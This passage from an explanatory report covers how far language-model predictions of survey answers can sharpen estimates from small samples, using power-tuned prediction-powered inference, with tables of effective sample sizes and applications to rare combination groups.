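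That adjustment helps only if the predictions track real differences between people. When they are mostly noise, it makes the estimate worse. A refinement called power tuning therefore multiplies the predictions by a number λ, which is 0 if they are useless. With the best λ and a very large N, the variance of the estimate is (1 − ρ²) times that of the plain average, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real answers. The estimate is then as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) people. For 30 real respondents, this gives:

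| Correlation | Effective number of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.3 |
| 0.3 | 33.0 |
| 0.6 | 46.9 |
| 0.9 | 157.9 |

With 30 people surveyed and a correlation of 0.3 between predictions and real answers, using the model improves precision as much as surveying three more people would, however many answers it simulates. Estimating λ from the same 30 people reduces that gain to roughly two people. Without tuning λ, the estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the model. For example, if predictions vary as much as real answers and correlate with them at 0.3, the untuned estimate is only as precise as one from 21 people without the model.

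Correlations of 0.6 look out of reach for most opinions, since those in the European study described earlier were below 0.3 even with 31 attributes per persona. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured the gains for 37 opinion questions in the General Social Survey and 46 health questions in another US survey. Their large file was the American Community Survey, with over three million people. The average gains in effective sample size were:

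| Source of predictions | Opinions | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models trained on earlier waves | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

A gain of 2.8% would be equivalent to having about 31 respondents instead of 30. Language models compare better with statistical models when a question is new. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, about the same as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. A statistical model trained on 100 answers reached 0.33.

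Using 100 real answers, Krsteski and colleagues reduced the errors in the table above to between 2% and 8% with tuned correction. The corrected estimates came almost entirely from the 100 people, since the average λ was only 0.15 for calories, 0.30 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The gain over using those people alone is therefore a fairer measure than the drop in error, and it ranged from 1% to 14%. Without tuning, the simulated answers reduced the effective sample size by about a third or more on average.

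Researchers cannot use the same real answers for both fine-tuning and correction, so they have to divide them. With 1,000 answers about calories, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest bias by using 20% for fine-tuning and the rest for correction. A researcher with 30 answers should probably use them all for correction.

### What correction can do for a combination group

Simulated answers can improve the estimate for Black Republicans only if they correlate with real answers within that group. If the personas include only race and party, the simulated answers differ only by chance, so they can't correlate with real differences within the group, and the best estimate is the average of the 30 real answers. The personas need other facts, such as age, religion or past opinions, and the large file must contain the same facts for many Black Republicans. The American Community Survey would not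 work because it does not record party, but a large political survey might, even if it did not ask the target question.

A more promising way to use real answers is to estimate the model's error from all respondents and apply that correction to the rare group. This should work to the extent that all personas share the same error. Kim did essentially this with EXAONE and reduced the error for missing groups from 14.4 to 9.5 points. The correction may not help every group. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to their calorie estimates, the error fell for six of seven single-attribute groups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

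Two recent methods combine a shared correction with each group's own answers:

- *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) corrects each group separately and then pulls the noisiest results towards a regression across groups, much as MRP does.
- Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, learn from other groups or questions how a model's scores relate to human ones. They rescale the model's scores accordingly before correcting them with the target group's own answers.

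Emmenegger and colleagues proved that with large samples, their method improves on ordinary tuned correction only if the relationship between the model's scores and human scores is curved. Simulated yes-or-no answers take only two values, and a straight line can always join two points, so a researcher would need probabilities or ratings from the model to benefit from this method.

Both methods were developed for evaluating AI systems. No published study seems to have tested them, fine-tuning, or ordinary prediction-powered inference on the opinions of groups with two or more attributes. Wei and Zhu suggest using their method for such groups, but they illustrate this with a calculation instead of real groups. They also warn that very small groups can make the correction unstable and its confidence intervals unreliable, and 30 respondents may well be too few.
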